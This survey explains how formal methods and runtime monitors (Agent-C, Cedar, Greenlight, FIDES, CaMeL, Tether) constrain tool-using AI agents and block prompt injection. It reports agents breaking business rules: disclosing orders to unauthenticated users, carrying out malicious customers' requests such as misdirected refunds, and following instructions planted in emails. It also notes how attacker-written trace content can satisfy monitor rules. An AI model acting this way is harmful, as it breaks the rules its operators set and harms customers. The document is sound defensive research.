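With open-weight models, whose internal probabilities are accessible, Agent-C checks tool calls during text generation. The model first writes the name of the tool and then its arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as a string instead of a number, Agent-C discards only that argument. Once the call is complete, the solver checks it against the rules. If the call fails, Agent-C rewinds the text to before the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected choice.

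Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens, so Agent-C cannot rewind the text these models generate. Instead, it waits for a complete tool call, checks it and, if it breaks a rule, discards it and sends the entire prompt again. This version enforces the same rules, but less efficiently. When Kamath and colleagues ran both versions with the open model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, both achieved 100% conformance. Resending the prompt raised the discarded output from about 18 tokens per model call to 257, and completed tasks fell from 42.1% to 36.5%.

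Agent-C limits the number of retries. When they run out, it substitutes a call named `emit_error`, which only records an error message for the model to read on its next turn. The forbidden call never runs, but the customer's request may go unfulfilled. If the agent tries to finish while an After or Exists rule is unmet, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error. The main theorem covers only runs without this mark. In a run that ends in error, every call still satisfies the Before and Forall rules, but a required follow-up may be missing.

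The proof is the induction given above, plus a step showing that a compliant trace stays compliant when Agent-C adds a tool's output to it after the tool runs. This holds because the language forbids rules from referring to the output of the current call or any future call.

### The authentication rule on real traces

For reading an order, Kamath and colleagues encoded the shop's identity check as a Before rule. Slightly shortened, its translation is

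∀t [ tool(t) = get_order_details ⇒ ∃t′ < t ( tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(t′) ≠ error ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t)) ) ]

The agent may read an order only if an earlier lookup succeeded and returned the customer who owns that order.

In one τ-bench task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera from order #W8855135. A compliant trace starts with `find_user_id_by_email`. This rule does not restrict that tool, so the call runs and returns Sofia's user ID. The agent then proposes `get_order_details` for her order at t = 2. The solver can set t′ = 1, the step where the lookup succeeded and returned the ID of the order's owner, so the formula is satisfiable and the call runs.

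A violating trace starts with `get_order_details` at t = 1. The rule requires an earlier step t′ < 1, but none exists and no later action can add one, so the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable and Agent-C discards the call. In the experiments, an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether actions follow rules written in English, attempted this call immediately. DynaGuard allowed the call, and the agent disclosed the order's details to someone it had not authenticated.

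The ownership condition can also block a call. In an adversarial task, Sophia Hernandez authenticates correctly and then asks to return a laptop from order #W7764382, which belongs to Ethan Thomas. An earlier lookup succeeded, but its output does not match the order's owner, so the formula is again unsatisfiable. With the model Qwen3-14B, Agent-C rejected the call, and the agent eventually passed the conversation to a human. When guarded by AgentSpec instead, the same model tried to fetch the order without checking who owned it.

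### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. For each setting, they also wrote 17 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the rules forbid. They ran the experiments three times, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. Conformance is the share of runs that followed the encoded rules. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed correctly while following the rules. Dantas and colleagues call this the safe success rate.

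Across all tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both leading models at the time. These averages combine very different results:

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
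| GPT-5, adversarial retail | 70.6% | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-5, adversarial airline | 78.4% | 100% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, adversarial retail | 23.5% | 100% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, adversarial airline | 47.1% | 100% | – | – |

Without Agent-C, Claude followed the rules in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but in fewer than a quarter of the adversarial ones, although its prompt contained the rules. In 29% of the adversarial retail tasks, it did everything the malicious customer wanted. In one task, it tried to refund a credit card payment to a PayPal account. With Agent-C, neither model completed a harmful task.

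The gains in utility are modest, and Claude's gain on airline tasks is about the size of the variation between trials, but they show that blocking actions doesn't have to reduce the number of completed tasks. For example, when Agent-C rejected an order lookup that the model tried before authenticating the customer, the model often authenticated the customer on its next attempt and then finished the task.

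The comparison with other guards used only the open-weight Qwen3 models. These are the results on ordinary tasks for the largest of them, with 32 billion parameters:

| Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
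| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |

DynaGuard rejected so many calls that the retail agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no guard. AgentSpec did much better, and its airline utility was slightly higher than Agent-C's. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and they argue that its language cannot express conditions on the tools' data. But AgentSpec's conditions are Python functions, which could presumably query a database, so different rules might have narrowed the gap with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues left DynaGuard and AgentSpec out of the tests with GPT-5 and Claude, arguing that neither can guarantee conformance, so we don't know how a simpler monitor would have performed with those models.

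With the 32-billion-parameter model, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec, 494 with DynaGuard and 333 with no guard. DynaGuard also needed about 12 gigabytes more graphics memory than Agent-C because it runs a second language model.

Agent-C's results appear to come only from its developers' experiments. The later papers on Soteria and MENTOR cite Agent-C but include no runs of it.

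### What 100% conformance means

The theorem predicts a perfect score, because no executed call can count as a violation if the monitor works and the evaluators judge the traces by the rules it enforces. The 100% is therefore good evidence that the software works as designed, but not that the encoded rules match the shop's written ones. The utility score is more informative because no theorem determines it in advance.

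A trace can record consent that the customer never gave. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed` to make the customer's consent visible in the trace, and their rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier call to it with the right action and order number. But the agent makes that call itself, so if it misreads "let me think about it" as agreement, it can record a confirmation and cancel the order without breaking the rule. The check therefore relies on the language model to judge consent correctly, even though the monitor was supposed to constrain that model. A shop could fix this by having the customer press a button that the agent cannot operate.

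The monitor's refund rule has a smaller gap. It accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", even if the card doesn't belong to the customer. The refund tool in τ-bench may still catch the error.

Even specialists can easily make such errors. He and colleagues wrote between 24 and 41 formulas for each of their three benchmarks, using a language model for the first draft and checking the result against the written rules clause by clause. When they later audited their experiments, they still had to correct some specifications and add others. They too report 100% conformance for their system, with the same meaning.

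More expressive rules carry another risk because they depend on more of the trace, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* points out that an attacker may be able to write some of it. For example, if a rule permits payments to any supplier named in an earlier email, anyone who can email the agent can satisfy the rule, and the monitor will correctly report that it holds.

### Safe steps that lead to a dead end

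The induction argument shows that the agent never takes a forbidden step, but a permitted step can still prevent it from completing its task. Suppose the shop accepts one exchange request per order and a customer wants to exchange both a kettle and a lamp. The agent submits a request for the kettle alone, which the monitor allows because it breaks no rule. The monitor then has to block the request for the lamp, so the customer can't exchange both items. The monitor could not have warned the agent earlier because it had access to the rules and the trace, but not to what the customer wanted.

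Agent-C's solver looks ahead only by searching for a continuation that satisfies the rules, and that continuation may depend on what people or systems outside the agent do. Suppose one rule requires every hold on a customer's card to be released later, and another requires a supervisor's approval for a release. The solver accepts the hold because the supervisor could approve the release. If the supervisor refuses, the agent can neither release the hold nor finish without an error.

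*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) treats the run as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. An algorithm works out in advance which calls would make a later violation unavoidable. The monitor blocks those calls as well as immediate violations, and suggests a permitted call that makes progress. The evaluation used 57 retail tasks adapted from τ²-bench, with five attempts at each. The open model Gemma 4 succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks without a guard, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR's suggestions. Agents under the older guards often wasted work by repeating the same blocked call.

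To look ahead, the monitor relies on two language models. One translates the written manual into logic, and the other converts task descriptions and free-text tool results into facts the monitor can use. If either makes a mistake, the monitor may block a useful call or permit a bad one. Anand and colleagues say their method does not yet suit agents that talk to people, which excludes much of customer service.

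Soteria instead has the agent write a plan first, which a program verifier checks against the rules before any tool runs. The plan then helps the agent find another way to do the task when the monitor blocks a call. With Claude Opus 4.6, agents safely completed 90.4% of retail tasks, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative that He and colleagues tested. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and file-handling tasks, the agents obeyed every rule but completed only 9% to 19% of tasks, depending on which of four models they used.

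The monitor was still needed alongside plan verification. When He and colleagues turned it off in tests with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, only 80% of runs followed the rules. Some plans had not fully passed verification, and the model did not always follow its plans. With the monitor on, 100% of runs followed the rules, and safe success rose from 50% to 60%.

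## What can be proved about the rules and workflow before the agent runs?

A monitor enforces its rules even when they are wrong. If an engineer accidentally permits refunds to any card, the monitor will allow them all. Engineers can look for such mistakes before the agent runs. A program can translate many rule sets into logical formulas and many workflows into graphs, then search them exhaustively. The resulting proofs are about the rules or the graph, so they hold whatever the language model does. They protect the shop only if a monitor enforces those rules or the software follows that graph.

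### Comparing old rules with new ones

A typical rule set contains permissions P₁, …, Pₙ and prohibitions F₁, …, Fₘ. If prohibitions take priority and everything else is denied by default, the rule set becomes one formula about a request r:

Allowed(r) = (P₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Pₙ(r)) ∧ ¬(F₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Fₘ(r))

Suppose the shop's agent may read product manuals from one folder on a file server. The agent now needs warranty documents too, and a developer proposes to allow any request to that server. With h standing for the server's address, the two rule sets are

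Old(r) = host(r) = h ∧ method(r) = GET ∧ path(r) starts with "/manuals/"

New(r) = host(r) = h

GET is the web method for reading, while others, such as POST and DELETE, usually change something. A reviewer wants to know whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones deny. They can check this with a containment query, which tests whether the new set of allowed requests lies inside the old one. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presents such queries as a way for NVIDIA to reason about permission changes in long-running agents.

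The solver searches for a request that satisfies New(r) ∧ ¬Old(r), which expands to

host(r) = h ∧ (host(r) ≠ h ∨ method(r) ≠ GET ∨ path(r) does not start with "/manuals/")

The first option in the brackets contradicts the condition on the host, but either of the others will do. The solver might return this counterexample:

| Part of the request | Value |
|---|---|
| Host | h |
| Method | DELETE |
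| Path | /manuals/kettle.pdf |

The new rule would therefore let the agent delete the kettle manual. The solver returns only one example, so it could instead have returned a GET request for `/payroll/may.csv`. To look for newly readable files, the reviewer adds the condition method(r) = GET and runs the query again.

The developer then narrows the proposal to GET requests for `/manuals/` and `/warranties/`. The query still has a solution, such as a GET request for `/warranties/lamp.pdf`, but the developer wanted to allow this access. A counterexample shows that a change adds access, and a person has to decide whether the addition is acceptable. Once the reviewer has approved the warranty folder, the solver searches for a request that the new rules allow but that neither the old rules nor this approval covers, and finds none.

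"No solution" here proves that the change allows nothing new except reading warranties, for every possible method and path. There are infinitely many paths, so no set of test requests could establish this. The result doesn't show that the old rules were sensible or that GET requests are harmless, because an agent can send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests. The formula must also match the software that enforces the rules. If the solver and the monitor treat `/manuals/../payroll/may.csv` as a path inside `/manuals/`, but the file server resolves it to the payroll folder, the payroll is exposed even though the proof is correct.

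### Cedar, a language built for such questions

Some rule languages are too expressive for this method. AgentSpec's conditions, for example, are Python functions, and no algorithm can determine for every pair of Python programs whether one ever accepts a request that the other rejects. Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, is deliberately less expressive so that such comparisons are decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) lists ease of analysis among the language's design goals, along with speed, safety and ease of use.

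AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives this example on its open-source blog:

```
permit(
    principal,
    action in [Action::"view", Action::"comment"],
    resource
) when {
    principal == resource.owner
};
```

A Cedar rule lets people view and comment on resources they own. To check whether it could ever let anyone else view a resource, Cedar's compiler turns the rule into a formula and adds the condition that the principal (whoever makes the request) is not the owner. The formula now requires both principal = owner and principal ≠ owner, so the SMT solver CVC5 finds no solution, which proves that the rule never lets anyone but the owner view a resource.

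Cedar has no loops, recursion or user-defined functions. Each rule is a finite combination of comparisons, membership tests and simple text patterns, so the compiler can translate it into a finite formula that solvers can decide. The project's page, CNCF's *Cedar*, describes the analysis as sound, complete and decidable. Completeness means that if the analysis reports that the rules allow a forbidden request, they really do, so reviewers don't waste time on false alarms. Decidability does not guarantee a quick answer, and solver load is a practical concern in production.

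AWS wrote the compiler in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so its engineers can prove statements about the compiler itself. These proofs matter because a translation error could make the solver check different rules from the ones the shop uses. Users still have to trust the solver and Lean's own checker.

AWS also uses Cedar for agents, in a service called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. According to AWS, the service intercepts all agent traffic through its gateways and checks each request before allowing access to a tool. In one example from AWS's technical guide, an agent asks to refund $450. The gateway turns this tool call into a Cedar request. The user's login token supplies the principal, the tool's name supplies the action, the gateway is the resource, and the tool's arguments become the context. The rule permits the refund if the username is "refund-agent"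 and the amount is below $500.

A solver can prove that this rule never permits a single refund of $500 or more. It can also show that the rule permits a refund of minus $1, because the amount has no lower limit. Whether that would charge the customer depends on the refund tool. A solver checks only the properties people specify, so a useful review needs a list of properties to check as well as the rules.

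Cedar evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones, so the refund rule would permit two refunds of $450 on the same order. Cedar also cannot express the shop's consent rule by itself, because that rule depends on what the customer has already agreed to. The surrounding software can add a running total or a record of consent to each request, but any proof about the rules then depends on that information being correct.

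### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents in sandboxes, which are environments with limited access to files and networks. Each sandbox has a supervisor outside the agent's workload. According to NVIDIA's product page, the supervisor checks outgoing requests and can allow a read while blocking a write through the same service. It also keeps the real passwords and access keys, and adds them to a request only after the request passes the checks.

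OpenShell's prover uses Z3 to check what a sandbox's rules permit in combination. Suppose the rules let an agent read a code repository through a web interface, with GET requests only, and also let the program `git` connect to the same host without inspection by the supervisor. Each permission may look reasonable to a reviewer, but together they let the agent change the repository, because `git` can upload code. The prover searches for write bypasses like this and for routes by which data could leave the sandbox. It relies on a description of what each program can do, so it could miss this bypass if the description omitted `git`'s ability to upload.

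Watson traces this work back to AWS's proofs about access rules for cloud servers and storage. NVIDIA also adopted AWS's policy language, Cedar, in November 2026. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives three reasons for the choice: comparisons between rule sets are decidable, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to temporal rules. Raman lists both the prover and temporal rules as future work, so a proof about an OpenShell rule set should not yet be taken to cover the order of an agent's actions.

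### AWS Greenlight

On 1 December 2026, AWS launched a preview of Greenlight, a service that combines a monitor with checks on the rules before they take effect. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. Greenlight denies access to every tool and network destination unless the customer has allowed it. A language model drafts rules from material the customer selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.

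Approved rules go to an AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Both sit outside the agent's own software, which AWS says prevents the agent from changing or bypassing the rules.

Rules written by different departments can easily conflict. Suppose the security team requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before opening the account, but the support team requires it to open the account first because the security question is stored there. A monitor that enforced both rules would always block both actions. If v and o are the positions of the two actions in the trace, the rules require v < o and o < v, so a solver can report before launch that no run can include either action.

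In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, the analyst Frank Dickson notes that AgentCore, through its Cedar rules, and an open-source toolkit that Microsoft released in April already enforced rules outside the agent. He sees Greenlight's advance in the checking done before the agent runs. Its solver works through every order in which the agent might call its tools, the rules can depend on what has already happened in the task, and the service looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

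A checker can cover every order in which an agent might call its tools without listing the orders. An agent with 15 tools can make ten calls in about 577 billion different orders. But if the rules depend on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the customer has authenticated, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of facts. The checker examines what each tool could do in each combination, which makes 15,360 cases and covers runs of any length. Amounts and names can't be listed this way, but a solver can help check rules that depend on them.

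Testing a rule in one scenario doesn't prove that it will hold in others. That requires a proof that covers them, and the customer needs a new proof when the rules or the tools change. AWS goes too far in claiming, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, that a rule that holds in one scenario can be trusted in any situation, so customers will need to test each rule only once.

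According to Dickson, AWS's own documentation gives more caveats. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". Greenlight has no information about who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies it. A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling. Some checks end without a conclusion. The permissions check covers only the gateway the customer names and does not establish that the agent cannot reach a different one.

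Another analyst in the same report, Shashi Bellamkonda, asks what happens when an agent attempts something that no rule covers. Default denial blocks the agent from using an unapproved tool, but it helps less when the agent uses an approved tool in an unexpected way, such as putting a customer's address in the "notes" field of a refund.

Greenlight can show that a set of rules is consistent but not that the rules are right, as Dickson points out. AWS says developers need no expertise in automated reasoning to use it, but they still need to know their own business rules, which in many companies include unwritten exceptions. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told consulting firms that customers "need your help" to put such tools in place. The early customers Pogorelec names, including Delta Air Lines,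 were still planning their use of the service in December, so there is little evidence of its value in practice.

### Checking a workflow graph

Many companies write an agent's workflow as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges show which step may follow which. The language model may classify a request or draft a reply within a step, but ordinary software controls the route through the graph. Developers can therefore inspect the possible routes before the agent runs.

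*Agentproof* extracts such graphs automatically from four major agent frameworks, so engineers don't have to build a model by hand. It then runs six structural checks that need no rules from the user. For example, the checks find steps that the agent can enter but has no way to continue from, and exits that no route reaches. When a check fails, Agentproof returns a path through the graph that shows the problem.

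For rules about order, it combines the graph with an automaton. Take a refund workflow with five steps and this intended route:

look up order → human review → issue refund → reply

The fifth step, "retry", handles database errors. A developer meant to connect it back to "look up order" but connected it to "issue refund". The rule is that no refund may be issued before a human review. The rule's automaton has three states: "not reviewed", "reviewed" and "violated". It starts in "not reviewed", moves to "reviewed" at the review step, and moves to "violated" if the agent issues a refund first.

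The checker explores pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state:

1. It starts with "look up order" and "not reviewed".
2. One edge leads to "human review", where the automaton changes to "reviewed". The refund that follows is allowed.
3. Another edge leads to "retry", where the automaton is still in "not reviewed".
4. The edge from "retry" leads to "issue refund", and the automaton moves to "violated".

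The checker reports the path look up order → retry → issue refund. Ordinary tests could easily miss this path because it occurs only when the database fails. Once the edge is corrected, the search ends without reaching "violated", which proves that the rule holds on every path in the graph, including those that pass through "retry" any number of times.

The search takes little compute because it visits each pair of a step and an automaton state at most once. A graph with 5,000 steps and a three-state automaton has at most 15,000 pairs. Agentproof verified graphs of this size in less than a second.

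The *Agentproof* evaluation used 18 workflows. Five (28%) had structural defects such as dead ends and unreachable exits. Ten (56%) had no human review step when the checker applied a rule requiring one. The researchers selected the workflows, so these rates do not show how common the faults are in deployed agents. A missing review step is also a fault only if the workflow needs one, and an agent that only answers questions about opening hours may not. All 15 temporal rules in the evaluation could be written in Agentproof's rule language, which has seven forms and covers only safety properties. The same rules can also run as a monitor while the agent is running. *Agentproof* recommends using both, because checking the workflow graph first leaves fewer faults for the monitor to catch.

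### When the agent invents its plan

A workflow check is informative only if the graph rules something out. Many agents, including the retail agent in τ-bench, have no fixed workflow. Such an agent's graph has one node for the model, with edges to every tool and back.

A checker testing whether a refund can precede a review immediately finds a counterexample in this graph, in which the model calls the refund tool first. The result is correct, but it would be the same however careful the model is, and for almost any rule about order. Adding the model's instructions to the graph would not help, because instructions do not remove edges. An agent that writes its own programs or starts other agents is even harder to check, since its steps may not exist until the run begins.

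One option is to make the agent commit to a plan and verify the plan before any tool runs, as Soteria does. Engineers can also verify the software between the model and its tools, and leave the model free to propose anything. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) develops this second approach. It represents the AI as an oracle that may emit any action of the permitted types, with any arguments. The proof must then show that the surrounding software enforces the rule for every such action, so it does not depend on the model's training or intentions.

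The shop's consent rule says that the shop may carry out only returns that customers have approved. If C is the set of approved returns and R is the set of returns carried out, the rule requires R ⊆ C. The software executes a proposed return x only if x ∈ C, and it never removes an approval from C, so no single action can break the rule. The same induction that justifies a run-time monitor extends this result to any number of actions, so the proof doesn't require predicting the agent's plan.

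The proof covers the monitor's code, and engineers can complete it before deployment. This method works for properties that can be stated in terms of the actions the monitor handles, their arguments and the monitor's own state. If one permitted action is "run this command", the monitor receives the whole command as a single piece of text, so it needs a reliable description of the command's effects before it can enforce a rule about, say, deleted files. Rules that follow data from one action to the next also need labels, as in *Tether*.

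### Generating a monitor and proving it correct

*VeriGuard* (2025) gives a language model a description of the agent and a security request in ordinary English. From these, the model writes a function that will approve or reject the agent's actions, along with formal constraints that the function must satisfy. A verifier then tries to prove that the function meets the constraints.

Suppose the request is "refunds must go to the original payment method", and the model writes:

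```
def allow_refund(order, method, amount):
    if amount < 10:
        return True
    return method == order.paid_with
```

The function must return true only when the refund method is the one used to pay for the order. Its first two lines, perhaps a shortcut for small refunds, break this constraint. A verifier would find a counterexample, such as a $5 refund to a different card. Once the model removes those lines, the verifier can prove the constraint for every order, method and amount.

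The function runs inside a monitor that intercepts the agent's actions before they execute. When the monitor detects a violation, VeriGuard can end the task, block the action or revise the plan with the agent. Verification happens offline, so each check at run time only executes an ordinary function. Agent-C instead calls a solver whenever the agent proposes a tool call.

VeriGuard proves that the function satisfies its constraints. A function that rejects everything would also satisfy the refund constraint, so the developer needs a second constraint, or tests, to ensure that legitimate refunds pass. The larger weakness is that the same language model writes both the code and the constraints. If the model misreads the shop's gift-card exception as covering any gift card, as Agent-C's refund rule does, and makes the same mistake in both, the verifier will still accept the code.

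## Can an agent be kept from leaking secrets or obeying untrusted data?

A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can follow an instruction in an email as if it came from the user. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in web pages, emails or files that the agent will read.

Training can make a model better at ignoring planted instructions, but it gives no guarantee. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises designers to assume that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or because of an injection. Information-flow labels provide a firmer defence. Software labels each piece of data as secret or untrusted, the labels follow the data, and a monitor checks them before each tool call. Their guarantee covers where labelled data goes, provided that the labels are correct.

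### How labels combine

Labels have an order, written ⊑, which means "is no more restrictive than". For confidentiality, public ⊑ secret, and for integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted. Data may move towards the more restrictive label but not back, so an agent may put public text into a secret file but not secret text into a public one.

When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes their join, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A summary of a secret contract from a trusted source and a public web page from an untrusted one is therefore both secret and untrusted:

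(secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted)

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes finer labels that list who may read a document. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev another, only Ben and Chloe may read a text made from both. An integrity label can likewise list everyone who might have written a document. When documents are combined, the join of their integrity labels is the union of the lists, because anyone on them might have influenced the result.

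A few rules determine how labels spread. In *Tether*, a monitor for agents that run shell commands, σ(f) is the label on file f and c is the label on the agent's context. Slightly simplified, the main rules are:

| Action | Effect on labels |
|---|---|
| Read file f | c becomes c ⊔ σ(f) |
| Write to file f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ c |
| Copy file f over file g | σ(g) becomes σ(f), and c stays the same |

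An agent can copy a secret file without reading it, so copying leaves the context's label unchanged. Once the agent reads the file, the label changes, and everything the model writes afterwards carries the new label. This rule is cautious, since the model may not have used the secret, but no reliable method exists for tracing which parts of its context influenced an answer.

### One upload, two verdicts

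*Tether* illustrates the rules with a company that keeps an inventory of its servers in `data/servers.csv`, which has the label "sensitive". The agent may read the inventory for local checks, and it may upload public status reports to the code-hosting site GitHub. The rule is

G(upload(f) ⇒ c ⊔ σ(f) ⊑ public)

The agent then proposes three commands:

| Step | Command | Label on the report beforehand | Verdict |
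|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `scratch/report.txt` | Public | Allowed |
| 2 | Copy `data/servers.csv` over `scratch/report.txt` | Public | Allowed; the report becomes sensitive |
| 3 | Upload `scratch/report.txt` | Sensitive | Denied |

The first and third commands are identical, so rules without memory, such as Cedar's, cannot distinguish them. Rules about past actions can, but only if their author anticipates how the data will move. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the author needs a second rule. With m kinds of copying action, covering every chain of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, which is 780 for five kinds of action and up to four copies. A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a harmless report copied from a public template.

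The single rule above covers chains of any length when data is labeled, because each copy keeps the label of its source. The report copied from the template is still labeled public, so the agent can upload it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Once an ordinary agent reads an email from a stranger, its whole context is labeled untrusted, and a rule that allows important actions only from a trusted context will block most of its remaining work. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, avoid this by keeping the email out of the planning model's context.

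*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as using two language models. The first receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python, but never reads the data that the tools return. The second, which has no tools, processes that data. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the rules at each tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise meeting notes and email the summary to Ben. The program fetches the notes, asks the second model to summarise them, and emails the result. An instruction planted in the notes could distort the summary, but it can't make the agent send a second email, because the program contains no such step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may influence which of the program's existing branches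 runs, but it cannot add a new one. The rules on individual values are still necessary, since a correct plan might take a recipient's address from an untrusted document.

This guarantee depends on the planner's instructions coming from a trusted source, and it can fail when agents delegate to one another. One agent may include text from a tool in the instructions it gives another, which then treats that text as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data, even if each agent has it individually. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels. On a benchmark they built for groups of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with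 this remedy, though the drop was smaller for stronger models. These agents had no rules on individual values, so the figures measure only the effect of separating planning from data.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step after the previous one has run. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

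Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the hidden data. Suppose a user says, "If any of my last three emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." The planner has an isolated model check for such a request and return only "yes" or "no". A rule can accept this untrusted answer because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. The isolated model then extracts the date and names into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. An email with false details can still produce a false calendar entry, but it can't make the agent do something unrelated.

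FIDES enforces two main kinds of rule. An important action requires a trusted context, and a message may go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it. The second rule alone would not prevent an injection, but it would limit the damage. Microsoft has since released FIDES as a component of its Agent Framework.

Costa and colleagues also prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls on the stored data, and write d₁ =ₚ d₂ if two databases contain the same public data. Then

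d₁ =ₚ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =ₚ g(d₂)

So the secret data doesn't affect what that sequence writes in public places. But the agent's choice of sequence may depend on a secret and so reveal it without copying it, as the choice of slot did in the calendar example. Preventing this too would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Their proof also assumes that the language model is deterministic.

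### Security and completed work on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with planted instructions that pursue 36 attackers' goals. Costa and colleagues tested several designs with GPT-4o, an older model. The percentages below are tasks completed when no attack took place:

| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
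|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding labels and rules to the ordinary agent stopped every attack but cut its average completion rate from 84% to 42%. By also hiding data, FIDES raised the rate to 50% and was equally secure. Part of the remaining gap arose because the model often confused variable names or failed to use the isolated model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

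The zeros need some qualification. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with rules. Costa and colleagues examined such cases and did not count calls that the monitor had blocked, actions that their rules allowed, or attacks that only altered the wording of a text. A user who relied on an altered summary might count that last kind as successful. The researchers also labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear.

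*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. CaMeL is weaker on tasks that can't be planned in advance. A later benchmark, AgentDyn, contains tasks whose next steps depend on what the agent finds, and *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of them in the configurations tested.

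### Following data through shell commands

CaMeL and FIDES rely on knowing what each tool does with its inputs. A coding agent breaks this assumption, because a command such as "run this script" reveals little about which files the script will read or where it will send them. Tether, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, observes the effects instead:

1. It runs the command in a temporary sandbox, where changes to files affect only a disposable layer and a proxy holds outgoing network requests.
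2. It records the system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system to open files, write data or connect to a network.
3. It translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
4. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against the rules and updates the labels.
5. If the rules allow everything, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

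System calls do not show which bytes influenced which. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved from the first to the second. This can cause a false block, but it avoids missing a real flow.

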